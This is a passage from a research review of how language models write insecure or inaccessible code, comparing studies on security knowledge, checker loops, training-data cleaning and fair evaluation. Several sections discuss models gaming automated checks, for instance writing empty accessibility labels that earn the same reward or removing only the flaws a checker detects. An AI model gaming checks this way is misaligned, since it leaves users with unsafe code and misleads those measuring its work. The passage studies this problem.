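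This gives up some of the consistency that made tools attractive. Fathallah and colleagues write that the model sometimes flagged violations that didn't exist or flagged the wrong element. They had no complete list of the faults on each page, so they couldn't measure how many the model missed. The model also worked from a single screenshot, which leaves out menus and pop-ups that open only after a click.

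The other option is to let tools handle the mechanical rules and leave the rest to people. CodeA11y's reminders were an attempt at this. No developer who used it left an image description empty, but half of them still wrote one that was useless to a blind visitor. When the reminders appeared in boxes that developers had to close, the developers read the first few and then began closing them unread.

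## Whether models lack the rule or fail to apply it

A model that writes an unsafe database query may never have learned the rule against it, or may have learned the rule but failed to apply it. If it never learned the rule, it needs training on material that teaches it. Otherwise, a reminder in the prompt, a reward during training or a checker's warning might get the model to apply what it has learned. The difference also matters to anyone waiting for better models, because a model that has already learned the rules gains little from being taught them again.

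### What models know about secure coding

Patir and colleagues measured this knowledge separately from the code that models write. They took 456 rules from OWASP and from CERT's standards for C and C++, and had a language model turn them into questions with fixed answers. A second model threw out faulty questions, which left 6,382. The questions cover four kinds of knowledge (examples shortened):

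| Kind of knowledge | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule requires | Do "use one component for all access checks" and "centralise access decisions" mean the same? | Yes |
| Why breaking it is dangerous | An application returns another user's profile without a permission check. Is the cause unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check? | A missing authorisation check |
| How to apply it | Several services handle authorisation in their own way, and some skip it. What is the best approach? | One shared component |
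| When it applies | Only auditors may process a report, and the system checks each user's role first. Does this count as access control? | Yes |

Four models took the test: Qwen2.5-14B, versions of it trained with SafeCoder and PurpCode, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. All four had higher mean scores on OWASP's rules (93.7% to 96.5%) than on CERT's (86.2% to 91.1%). On CERT's rules, every model did worst on the questions about why a violation is dangerous. Models therefore have some gaps in their knowledge of low-level programming, but these seem too small to explain how often their code fails.

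Security training didn't raise the scores. The SafeCoder version scored within a point of the original Qwen, and the PurpCode version did slightly worse on OWASP's rules. When this kind of training makes code safer, it probably does so by changing how the model writes code by default.

Human reviewers checked 100 questions and found the official answer correct for 93%, so the test can't reliably measure scores above about the mid-nineties. They also found that 84% of the questions tested the intended rule and not a neighbouring one.

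The questions are also easier than programming. The one about the user's profile nearly contains its own answer, but a request to build a profile page may not mention permissions at all, so the model has to notice that the rule applies. A high score shows that a model recognises a rule once someone has raised the subject, which is not enough to write secure code.

### How much of the gap is about security

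Patir and colleagues then compared the knowledge scores with joint pass rates. They report that the joint pass rate was 47.9 points lower than the knowledge score on CWEval and 72.9 points lower on BaxBench. (The results they list for individual systems average out to gaps of about 39 and 72 points, so the CWEval figure may cover a different selection.)

These gaps partly measure something other than unused security knowledge. Guessing gets half marks on yes-or-no questions but almost never produces a working web application. A program that doesn't work also lowers the joint pass rate, whatever the model knows about security:

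| Model and benchmark | Knowledge score | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CWEval | 90.6% | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BaxBench | 90.6% | 12.8% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | 92.3% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, BaxBench | 92.3% | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |

On BaxBench, 87% of Qwen's programs didn't work, so its results rarely show whether it could apply a security rule. Comparing knowledge with the last column is fairer and gives gaps of 21 to 61 points. These are still large, and they support the view that models often fail to use what they know.

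Across ten models, those that scored higher on knowledge tended to have higher joint pass rates (the rank correlation on CWEval was 0.71, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both measures). This doesn't show that knowledge leads models to write secure code, because a generally better model would do well on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-14B on knowledge, but its joint pass rate on BaxBench was seven times as high.

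### Four outcomes for working code

To find out what went wrong in programs that worked, Patir and colleagues took 176 exploits and had language models list the combinations of rules that would stop each one. Language models also judged whether each program followed such a combination. Comparing this judgement with the exploit test gives four outcomes:

| | The attack fails | The attack succeeds |
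|---|---|---|
| The program follows the rules | Principled success | Compliant but vulnerable |
| The program doesn't follow them | Secure by other means | Actuation failure |

In a principled success, the SafeCoder version of Qwen passed a user name and password to the database separately from the query. The same model also showed what Patir and colleagues call an actuation failure, meaning a failure to put knowledge into code, when it put a user's text into a web page without escaping it. They note that the model can explain the relevant rule, and conclude that it failed to recognise that the rule applied.

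A program can also be secure without using any of the listed defences. One agent had to keep files inside a particular folder, and it checked that each final path stayed there. The check worked, but the judges marked the program as non-compliant because that defence wasn't listed. There were 1,100 such results, which suggests that the lists left out many sound defences.

The 287 results that were compliant but vulnerable are harder to fit into a choice between ignorance and neglect. In one, the SafeCoder model had to put a user's text into an HTTP header, where a line break lets an attacker add headers of their own. The model restricted the type of header and validated the text, but it tested for the wrong thing. Here is the difference, in simplified Python:

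```python
# what the model tested: is this valid UTF-8?
value.encode("utf-8")

# what would have stopped the attack
if "\r" in value or "\n" in value:
    raise ValueError("line break in header")
```

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes, allows line breaks. The model had applied the rule "validate all input", so repeating it in the prompt would probably achieve little. A more specific rule might help, and so might an exploit test that shows the attack succeeding.

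The counts are approximate. In a sample of 100 judgements, the overall verdicts matched a human reviewer's about 82% of the time, after weighting for how common each outcome was.

### Whether models recognise flaws in their own code

Reviewing a program is more like writing one than answering a quiz is. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it while writing.

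The test can't fully support this, because all 89 programs were vulnerable. A model that flagged every program would have scored 100%, and Mistral Large did flag all 17 of its programs. Including safe programs would have shown whether the models could tell them from vulnerable ones. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool found the flaws, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

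Their other results complicate the idea that a reminder is enough to activate knowledge. Many of the flaws were in C code like this:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for `n` four-byte numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around at $2^{32}$, so if $n = 2^{30} + 1$, the product is 4 and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers. Many 64-bit systems would calculate this size correctly. Telling the models to guard against such overflows left the memory flaws essentially unchanged, and the average vulnerability rate across all tasks fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

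Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked models how confident they were in their own code. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 Python programs, then estimated the probability that each was secure. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% are in fact secure. The usual measure of error sorts the programs into groups by confidence and calculates

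$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i\bigr|$$

where $n_i$ is the number of programs in group $i$ and $N$ is the total. A model that always gives 90% and is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.7. The average errors were 0.25 for Gemini, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, nearly all from overconfidence. Between 17.5% and 38.3% of each model's programs failed even though the model had rated them at 80% or higher.

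Some of this overconfidence may arise because the prompt told the models to assume that the code worked, while the scoring counted broken programs as insecure. All three models are also well behind current models.

Siddiq and colleagues then used 125 tasks in real projects, where the model had to repair a known vulnerability. The model was given a description of the vulnerability, so it didn't need to notice the problem itself. Between 70% and 83% of the repairs still failed despite high confidence, counting those that broke the project.

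Models mostly identified vulnerabilities when Blain and Noiseux asked for them, but Siddiq and colleagues asked for a rating and usually received a favourable one. The wording of the requests may account for much of the difference. If so, neither result reliably indicates what a model would notice while programming.

### Signals inside the model

Models may also process information about security that doesn't show in their answers. As a model handles text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, recorded these while open-weight models chose between secure and insecure versions of the same code. They then calculated

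$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean activation}_{\text{secure}} - \text{mean activation}_{\text{insecure}}$$

This gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ associated with security. In an example about storing passwords, the activations pointed along $\mathbf{v}$ for the secure code and against it for code that used MD5, an outdated method. Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations while the model wrote a database query produced a safe query, and subtracting it produced one open to injection.

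Wendlinger and colleagues describe the models they tested, which had only 7 to 16 billion parameters, as "often aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. "Aware" is a strong word for a statistical signal, which might partly reflect how often names like MD5 appear in security warnings. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) also found that a simple classifier using a model's activations could separate secure from vulnerable code much better than prompting the model could. However, some of the classifier's success may come from the labels it was trained on.

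*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) assumes that coding models have security knowledge they don't use. In its method, a language model lists the risks of a task, and the coding model receives them as cues. But a model can mention security in its reasoning and still write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) searched the written reasoning of six models for security terms. Where such terms appeared, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the programs still failed security tests. A word search can't show whether the model was considering the right risk.

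### The parallel for accessibility

Patir and colleagues quizzed models on OWASP and CERT, but no one seems to have published a similar quiz on WCAG. The studies in Aljedaani and Mollik's review mostly compare ready-made models on practical tasks.

Microsoft's prompting experiment comes closest to showing which rules models have already learned. The sentence "All output MUST be accessible" contains no rules, yet it led the models to add skip links to most of the shopping pages, so they must have already learned about skip links but left them out without the prompt. Having the rule wasn't enough for color contrast, since many pages failed even when the instructions gave the exact contrast ratio.

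Huq and colleagues looked for signs of accessibility knowledge in the logs of the agents that built their 90 websites. They had readable summaries of the agent's reasoning for 81 runs. They searched these for accessibility and related terms such as ARIA, using automatic rules that they refined until the results agreed closely with human labels. Accessibility came up in 39 of the 81 runs, usually only once or twice. None of the runs included an accessibility check.

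When agents mentioned accessibility, they mostly wrote about names for controls, page structure, text alternatives, keyboard access and visible focus. Contrast, the one criterion that every site failed, was not among these main topics. Sites whose agents mentioned accessibility scored about two points higher than the others, but the link between the number of mentions and the score was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

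The logs suggest that about half of the agents never considered accessibility, and that the others considered parts of it but didn't check the result. The summaries don't record all of a model's reasoning, so an agent may have considered accessibility even if its summary doesn't mention it.

### Whether the corpus is the cause

If models know the rules but still break them, a common explanation is that their training data contains many more examples of code that breaks them than of code that follows them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, traces the problem to pretraining data. Blain and Noiseux similarly suggest that models omit overflow checks because most C code online omits them, but they didn't measure how often it does.

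The comparison of programming languages in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* offers some indirect evidence. One weakness concerns signed tokens, short texts that a website uses to confirm who a visitor is. A token names the method used to sign it, so a program should accept only the method it expects. Across all 32 models, working code got this wrong 73% of the time in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The Python library explains the difference:

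```python
# the library rejects this
jwt.decode(token, key)

# so working code names the method
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

Python code for loading YAML files was insecure 80% of the time, usually because it used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. The JavaScript code was never insecure, because its loader is safe by default. Escaping text for a web page takes one call in Python or Go, but in C the model has to write its own function. Gemini 3.7 Flash made almost no escaping mistakes in Python and Go but failed every time in C.

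Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers. This is good evidence that having a general rule isn't enough, since the same model follows it in one language and breaks it in another. It also suggests that library maintainers could remedy the problem, without any change to the model, by making the safe call the default.

The 4% doesn't show whether the corpus is the cause. A library that rejects unsafe calls keeps them out of working code both in the test and in public code. Models could therefore be copying cleaner Python examples or just writing whatever the library accepts, and either would produce the same 4%. CWEval also has so few tasks per weakness that the exact percentages may not hold for other code.

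### Experiments that cleaned the training data

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, changed the training data and kept the model the same. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions. The checker Semgrep flagged about 5% of these for faults of any kind, from security flaws to useless code. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy without the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions:

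| | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged fault | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Total faults | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security faults (calculated from published shares) | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval) | 51% | 50% |

Only the data differed between the two copies of the model, so the drop in bad output is evidence that bad examples cause it. Removing them barely affected functionality. Faults overall fell by 69%, but security faults fell by only about 45%. Semgrep both cleaned the data and checked the output, so the result may not hold for flaws it can't detect. Both copies had already been trained on a much larger uncleaned corpus, which might explain why so many security faults remained.

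Copying doesn't easily explain some other faults in the experiment. The model trained on all the data often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an `if` statement that did the same thing whether its condition was true or false. Improta and colleagues report that both faults are rare in the training data, so some bad code evidently comes from the model's own limitations.

One experiment fine-tuned models on fewer than 700 functions and varied how many were vulnerable. The models wrote vulnerable code more often when more of their training functions were vulnerable. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained two small models on Python code, one without the 6% of functions that a security checker had flagged. They tested the models on only five prompts, and most of the output was unusable. In one case, the model trained on the cleaned data wrote a safer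 database query, but Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence.

Vulnerable code can also be useful in training. The SafeCoder paper attributes the flaws it found to unsafe pretraining code, but when SafeCoder was trained without vulnerable code as examples of what to avoid, security fell by 5.1% for StarCoder-1B and 10.6% for Phi-2. So even if unsafe pretraining code causes the flaws, deleting it may not be the best remedy.

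A decisive experiment would train two models from scratch on the same corpus, with the violations repaired in one copy. Repairing the violations, unlike deleting them, would keep the subject matter and the amount of code the same. A third model, trained on a copy with an equal number of harmless edits, would show whether editing alone makes a difference. Researchers would run exploit tests on the programs, and evaluate the web pages with disabled testers and with checkers that weren't used for the repairs. They would also test each model's knowledge of the rules.

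If the model trained on repaired code followed the standards much more often but showed no more knowledge of them, the corpus would be the source of the violations. If all three models did equally badly, a likelier cause would be later training that rewards working code, or the difficulty of recognizing when a rule applies. Nobody seems to have run this experiment at the scale of current models. It would be expensive, and automatic repairs would leave in many of the violations that checkers don't detect.

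## Whether the gains survive a different test and leave the code working

A method can improve a checker's results without making pages easier to use or programs harder to attack. The model may learn to avoid only what the checker detects, which could be true of A11yn because axe-core both supplied its rewards and scored its pages. Or the model may fix the violations but break something else, as when the general accessibility Skill lowered agents' functional correctness by 19 points. To tell whether a gain is real, researchers need to measure it with a test that was not used to produce it and check that the code still works.

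### Labels that pass the check and mean nothing

Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, looked for faults that axe-core accepts in 300 pages generated by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In each case, the page has the required label or text, but it tells a screen-reader user nothing useful. They defined six types:

- an image described as "image"
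- a link that reads "Click here"
- a button that reads "Submit", with no sign of what it submits
- a heading that doesn't match its section
- a generic or wrong `aria-label`
- a form field labelled "Field 1"

The same three models then judged each page's HTML and reported 541 of these faults, nearly two per page. More than half were vague buttons and links.

The total of 541 faults is doubtful, because the paper's chart of faults by type adds up to 1,086. A second chart gives averages of 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8 faults per page for the three models that wrote the pages. Over 300 pages, 541 faults is 1.8 per page, which matches the highest average, while 1,086 is 3.6 per page, which matches the sum of all three. The 541 might therefore cover only GPT-4o's pages. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

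To test the judges, Calò and colleagues made 721 copies of pages and added one known fault to each. The three judges found between 80% and 92% of the faults. They did best on image descriptions (95%) and worst on mismatched headings (68%). These results don't show how often the judges report faults that aren't there, and deliberately added faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Four researchers with accessibility training also rated 324 elements from nine of the pages. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

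$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of elements they agree on and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. The average kappa was about 0.24, which Calò and colleagues call "fair". If both raters accept 80% of the elements, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 means they agree on only about 76%. The model judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

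Many disagreements were about borderline cases, such as a "Submit" button on a page with only one form. WCAG criterion 2.4.4 (level A) also accepts a vague link if the text around it makes the destination clear. The study is therefore good evidence that generated pages contain meaningless labels, but poor evidence of how many.

Calò and colleagues warn that training a model for high axe-core scores may teach it to write empty attributes, because an `alt` attribute earns the same reward whether or not it describes the picture. They didn't train a model to test this, but the warning is plausible, and none of A11yn's published results rule it out.

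### How much a security checker can miss

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an early measurement of the same problem in security. The developers of SecurityEval, a 2022 benchmark, tested code from GitHub Copilot for particular weaknesses. CodeQL found the weakness in 18.46% of the samples, and people who inspected the code found it in 73.84%, about four times as many. Both Copilot and CodeQL have changed a lot since then, so the ratio is mainly of historical interest.

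A checker that misses most flaws can still measure an improvement correctly. Suppose 80 of 100 programs are vulnerable and the checker flags a quarter of them, or 20. If training halves the number of vulnerable programs and the checker still flags a quarter, the flagged count also halves, from 20 to 10. But if training removes only the flaws that the checker can detect, the flagged count falls to zero while 60 programs are still vulnerable. This risk is greatest when the same checker selects the training examples or supplies the reward.

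### Prompts, training and an agent on the same tests

Patir and colleagues compared several fixes on the exploit tests of CWEval and BaxBench, which don't depend on a checker. Each system wrote one program per task. The table gives the share of programs that worked, the joint pass rate, and the secure share of the working programs, all in percent:

| Model and method | CWEval: works | CWEval: joint | CWEval: secure share | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: joint | BaxBench: secure share |
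|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, plain prompt | 68.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| with a security reminder | 68.1 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 12.2 | 5.1 | 41.7 |
| with self-criticism | 48.7 | 37.0 | 75.9 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 54.7 |
| trained with SafeCoder | 65.5 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 8.4 | 49.3 |
| trained with PurpCode | 51.3 | 30.3 | 59.0 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, plain prompt | 84.9 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 52.6 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
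| with a security reminder | 82.4 | 72.3 | 87.8 | 53.8 | 38.3 | 71.1 |
| with self-criticism | 59.7 | 57.1 | 95.8 | 38.5 | 30.6 | 79.5 |
| in an agent environment | 96.6 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 58.2 | 41.8 | 71.9 |

The reminder raised GPT's joint pass rate on CWEval from 60.5% (72 tasks) to 72.3% (86 tasks). It made 20 insecure programs secure and six secure programs insecure (p = 0.009), with no clear effect on whether the programs worked. With the same reminder, Qwen passed only two more tasks.

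Self-criticism slightly lowered GPT's joint pass rate on CWEval because so many programs stopped working. On BaxBench, it raised the number of secure, working applications from Qwen from 15 to 29 out of 392.

SafeCoder helped Qwen on BaxBench, where the number of applications that both worked and were secure rose from 15 to 33, but not on CWEval. (An appendix gives the BaxBench rate as 4.8%, but 17.1% of the applications worked and 49.3% of those were secure, which makes 8.4%, so two digits were probably swapped.) With PurpCode, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell by 11 points on CWEval. The secure share of its working code hardly changed, so the loss came almost entirely from programs that no longer worked. On BaxBench, the paper's text describes PurpCode as worse than the original model, but its table shows 4.6% for PurpCode and 3.8% for the original. The table's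 figures are consistent with one another, so the text is probably wrong. The difference is only three applications, too few to count as an improvement.

The largest gain came from running GPT inside Codex, which gave it files and a shell. This setup, which Patir and colleagues call the Codex Scaffold, had a joint pass rate of 91.6% on CWEval, although the agent never received exploit test results. Better software construction, the explanation they give, can't account for the whole gain. If the secure share of working code had stayed at 71.3%, the rise in working programs alone would have brought the joint pass rate to only about 69%, so most of the improvement was in security. Codex's built-in instructions or the chance to reread and run the code may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate these.

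The agent gained much less on BaxBench, possibly in part because of a fault in the setup. The agent produced no working Ruby applications, while the same model with a plain prompt succeeded on 32% of the Ruby tasks.

### When the safer choice breaks the program

The encryption task that GPT got wrong after criticising its own code shows how this can happen. The program had to use AES, a standard encryption method that has several modes. In CBC mode, a program splits the message into blocks and computes

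$$C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

where $P_i$ is a block of the message, $C_i$ is its encrypted form, $E_K$ is encryption with the key $K$, and $\oplus$ combines two blocks bit by bit. The first block has no predecessor, so the program must supply a starting value, $C_0$. If an attacker can predict this value, they can sometimes check guesses about what a message contains. The task tests for that weakness, and the narrow repair is to choose $C_0$ at random.

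GPT switched to GCM mode instead, which also detects tampering. GCM computes

$$C_i = P_i \oplus E_K(n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is a counter that changes with every block. The benchmark decrypts the result as CBC, so it gets nonsense. In a new project where the same program encrypts and decrypts, GCM might well be the better choice. In an existing one, the change would make the new data unreadable to every other program that expects CBC.

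Qwen made a similar mistake on a task that required the output of `ls -l`. It listed the folder with its own code, which prevented command injection but didn't produce the required output.

Patir and colleagues also tried prompts that contained the secure-coding rules relevant to each task. Across both benchmarks, the secure share of working code rose by 12.4 points over the plain prompt, but the joint pass rate fell by 1.1 points. Both can happen if fewer programs work. Suppose 60 of 100 programs work and 36 of those are secure, so the secure share is 60% and the joint pass rate is 36%. If the secure share rises to 72.4% and the joint pass rate falls to 34.9%, only about 48 programs still work. The secure share can even rise without any program becoming safer. If 12 insecure programs stop working, the 36 secure ones make up 75% of the remaining 48.

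Patir and colleagues recommend changing only the code that needs the defence and keeping the program's visible behaviour the same. SecGent's higher joint pass rates show that the trade-off between security and working code is avoidable.

### Two opposite results for the same methods

PurpCode's developers had already compared it with SafeCoder on CWEval's 25 Python tasks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Patir and colleagues ran the same tasks on a Qwen model of the same size, and the two methods changed places:

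| Joint pass rate, Python tasks | Liu and colleagues | Patir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48% | 60% |
| Trained with SafeCoder | 20% | 56% |
| Trained with PurpCode | 52% | 28% |

Each task is worth four percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance, but PurpCode's fall from 15 tasks to seven in the second test is hard to explain that way.

Differences in setup are a more likely cause. SafeCoder's developers had trained models with at most seven billion parameters, so both tests needed a new version of SafeCoder, and the two versions may differ. A test would also lower PurpCode's score if it omitted the model's short safety reminder or sometimes failed to extract the program from the model's reasoning. In Patir and colleagues' results, 56% of PurpCode's Python programs worked, compared with 92% for the original model, which would be consistent with such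 a problem. Neither paper gives enough detail to identify the cause, and a single test of either method is weak evidence.

### A retest of three earlier methods

SVEN and SafeCoder looked very successful in their developers' tests, which measured security with CodeQL and functionality on separate problems. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on the same programs. They also tested PromSec, which checks a program, has a trained model repair it, and rewrites the prompt to match the repaired version. It repeats this until the checker finds nothing or it reaches a limit.

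The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a set of Python problems with tests for both function and security. These are the results with ordinary prompts, as shares of all attempts:

| Method | Secure, by CodeQL | Secure, by Bandit | Secure, by GPT-4o | Secure and working, by tests | Doesn't run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
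| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL classified about two thirds of SafeCoder's attempts as secure, but only 3.0% passed the tests for both security and function.

Broken code explains part of the difference. In one task, a function had to read data submitted through a web form. PromSec's function tried to read it from the wrong place and crashed on every test, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated the function secure.

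Some of the paper's figures conflict. Tessa and colleagues report a stricter count, in which a program must satisfy both checkers, GPT-4o and the tests. SafeCoder scores 10.2% on this count but 3.0% on the tests alone, which is impossible because every program that meets the stricter standard also passes the tests. Both numbers are far below 64.8%, so the main finding holds, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

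A bigger limitation is that these tables don't include the original models without any security method. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the security methods damage functionality, but the results can't show this. If the original CodeLlama also scores 3.0% on these tasks, SafeCoder did no harm, and if it scores 1%, SafeCoder tripled the rate.

### Giving every method the same number of attempts

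A repair loop that calls a model four times has an unfair advantage over a single attempt. A fairer baseline uses four calls to write four separate programs and keeps the best one. Kadam used this baseline in a large re-evaluation from October 2026. It discards programs that fail the task's example tests, then picks the one with the fewest and least serious checker findings.

Kadam tested ten techniques, seven of them on all four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. Here are some of the results, averaged over the models. Except for the single attempt, every row uses four calls per task:

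| Method | Programs with a flagged security issue | Joint pass rate, CWEval | Joint pass rate, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 45.3% | 54.2% | 37.0% |
| Instruction to write better code, best of four | 42.5% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| Self-criticism | 40.1% | 53.4% | 39.2% |
| Retrieved guidelines and secure examples, best of four | 36.6% | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| Plain best of four | 35.7% | 58.0% | 42.9% |
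| Checker loop | 15.4% | 60.5% | 41.7% |

In the checker loop, the model receives up to three findings per round and revises its program. The system keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings. The loop cut the share of flagged programs by about two thirds, but on the exploit tests it did not beat best-of-four by more than the margin of error for any model. It clearly beat a single attempt only on BaxBench, and only for the two Gemma models.

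The same tools that drive the loop flagged some of the issues, so this is a direct example of a large gain on one test and a small gain on another. Training produced the same pattern. Kadam trained the Gemma models with reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that passed their tests and had no checker findings. Compared with best-of-four, the share of flagged programs fell from 36% to 28% for one model and from 38% to 29% for the other, but neither joint pass rate changed by more than the margin of error.

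The loop broke working code on some benchmarks but had no detectable effect on another. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, it lowered the share of problems solved from 96% to 90% for Opus 5.5 and from 96% to 86% for the larger Gemma model. On programming contests held after all four models had finished training, no technique made a detectable difference, although the test could have missed losses of less than about six points. HumanEval's problems are old and public, so the models may have memorised solutions and then altered them in the extra rounds. But the loop also lowered Opus 5.5's score by about nine points on new tasks in whole software projects, so memorisation can't explain every loss.

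Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 had fewer checker findings than best-of-n on CyberSecEval, but only six had a higher joint pass rate on CWEval. Only one of the 66, a readability technique, clearly beat best-of-n on its main target, which is about what chance would produce with so many comparisons.

### In defence of the methods

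The models in the January retest were small and old. SVEN controls models from the CodeGen family, and even the largest one that Tessa and colleagues used solved only 18.6% of HumanEval's short problems on the first try without SVEN. A model that weak can't reach a high joint pass rate, however secure its code is. SafeCoder's CodeLlama-7B is somewhat better but still far behind current models, and PromSec relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The retest therefore doesn't show how these methods would perform on a strong model, though Kadam's results for Gemma 4 give little reason to expect large gains.

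The tests are also strict. Tessa and colleagues counted the roughly 27% of SafeCoder's attempts that produced no program as failures. That is right for measuring what a user gets, but a missing program is a different problem from a vulnerable one. Some functional tests also require one exact behaviour, though a user who only wanted to see the files in a folder might have been happy with Qwen's replacement for `ls -l`.

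PromSec is designed to repair existing programs. In its developers' own tests, the repaired code passed all 20 functional checks they ran on a sample. The retest instead gave it unfinished functions to complete, like the one for the web form, so its 60% failure rate may be a poor measure of how well it repairs code.

Comparing with best-of-four is especially hard on training methods, because a trained model usually needs only one call per task, and matching four ordinary attempts with one call saves users a lot of money. When Kadam compared the training techniques with best-of-two instead, three out of ten improved on every measure they targeted, while none had against best-of-four. 51 of the 66 techniques did so against a single attempt. These counts don't account for the margin of error, but they suggest that many of the methods do something useful, even if drawing a few extra samples works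 about as well.

Kadam also had to rebuild 23 of the 66 techniques from their papers because their developers had published no code. Fourteen techniques had no published number to check the implementation against, so a poor result for one of them could reflect a faulty implementation.

### What a fair comparison needs

An evaluation should, at a minimum, test the same model without the method on the same tasks. Patir and colleagues include this comparison, as does Kadam. Tessa and colleagues don't, so their retest can show that the checkers' security figures were inflated but not whether SafeCoder helps. The evaluation should also test each method on the task it was built for, using the prompt format it was trained on.

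The final test has to be independent of whatever guided the method. For security, that means using exploit tests the model never received as feedback, along with functional tests on the same programs. Patir and colleagues recommend reporting three measures: the share of programs that work, the share that both work and are secure (the joint pass rate), and the share of working programs that are secure. The joint pass rate matters most to someone who wants to use the code, and the other two show whether a change in it came from functionality or security.

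Kadam recommends giving the baseline the same number of calls and using tasks that appeared after the model was trained. An equal number of calls is only a rough match, because one call can involve far more reasoning than another. Kadam couldn't match the reasoning exactly for Opus 5.5 because Anthropic doesn't report it separately. The comparison should also include the one-time cost of training.

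Running each task several times is just as important. With one attempt at each of CWEval's 119 tasks, a joint pass rate of 60% is uncertain by about nine points in either direction. Comparing two methods task by task reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but many of the differences in these studies are still too small to detect.

No similar comparison of prompting, training and feedback seems to exist for accessibility. A fair one would run checkers that weren't used in training or feedback, and would report both the number of pages with no violations and the average number of violations per page. It would include operating every form and menu, as Huq and colleagues did for their 90 websites, because a static scan doesn't show whether a repaired form still submits. People, including screen reader users, would also need to judge whether the labels make sense. Each page would need more than one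 judge, because Calò and colleagues found low agreement among judges.
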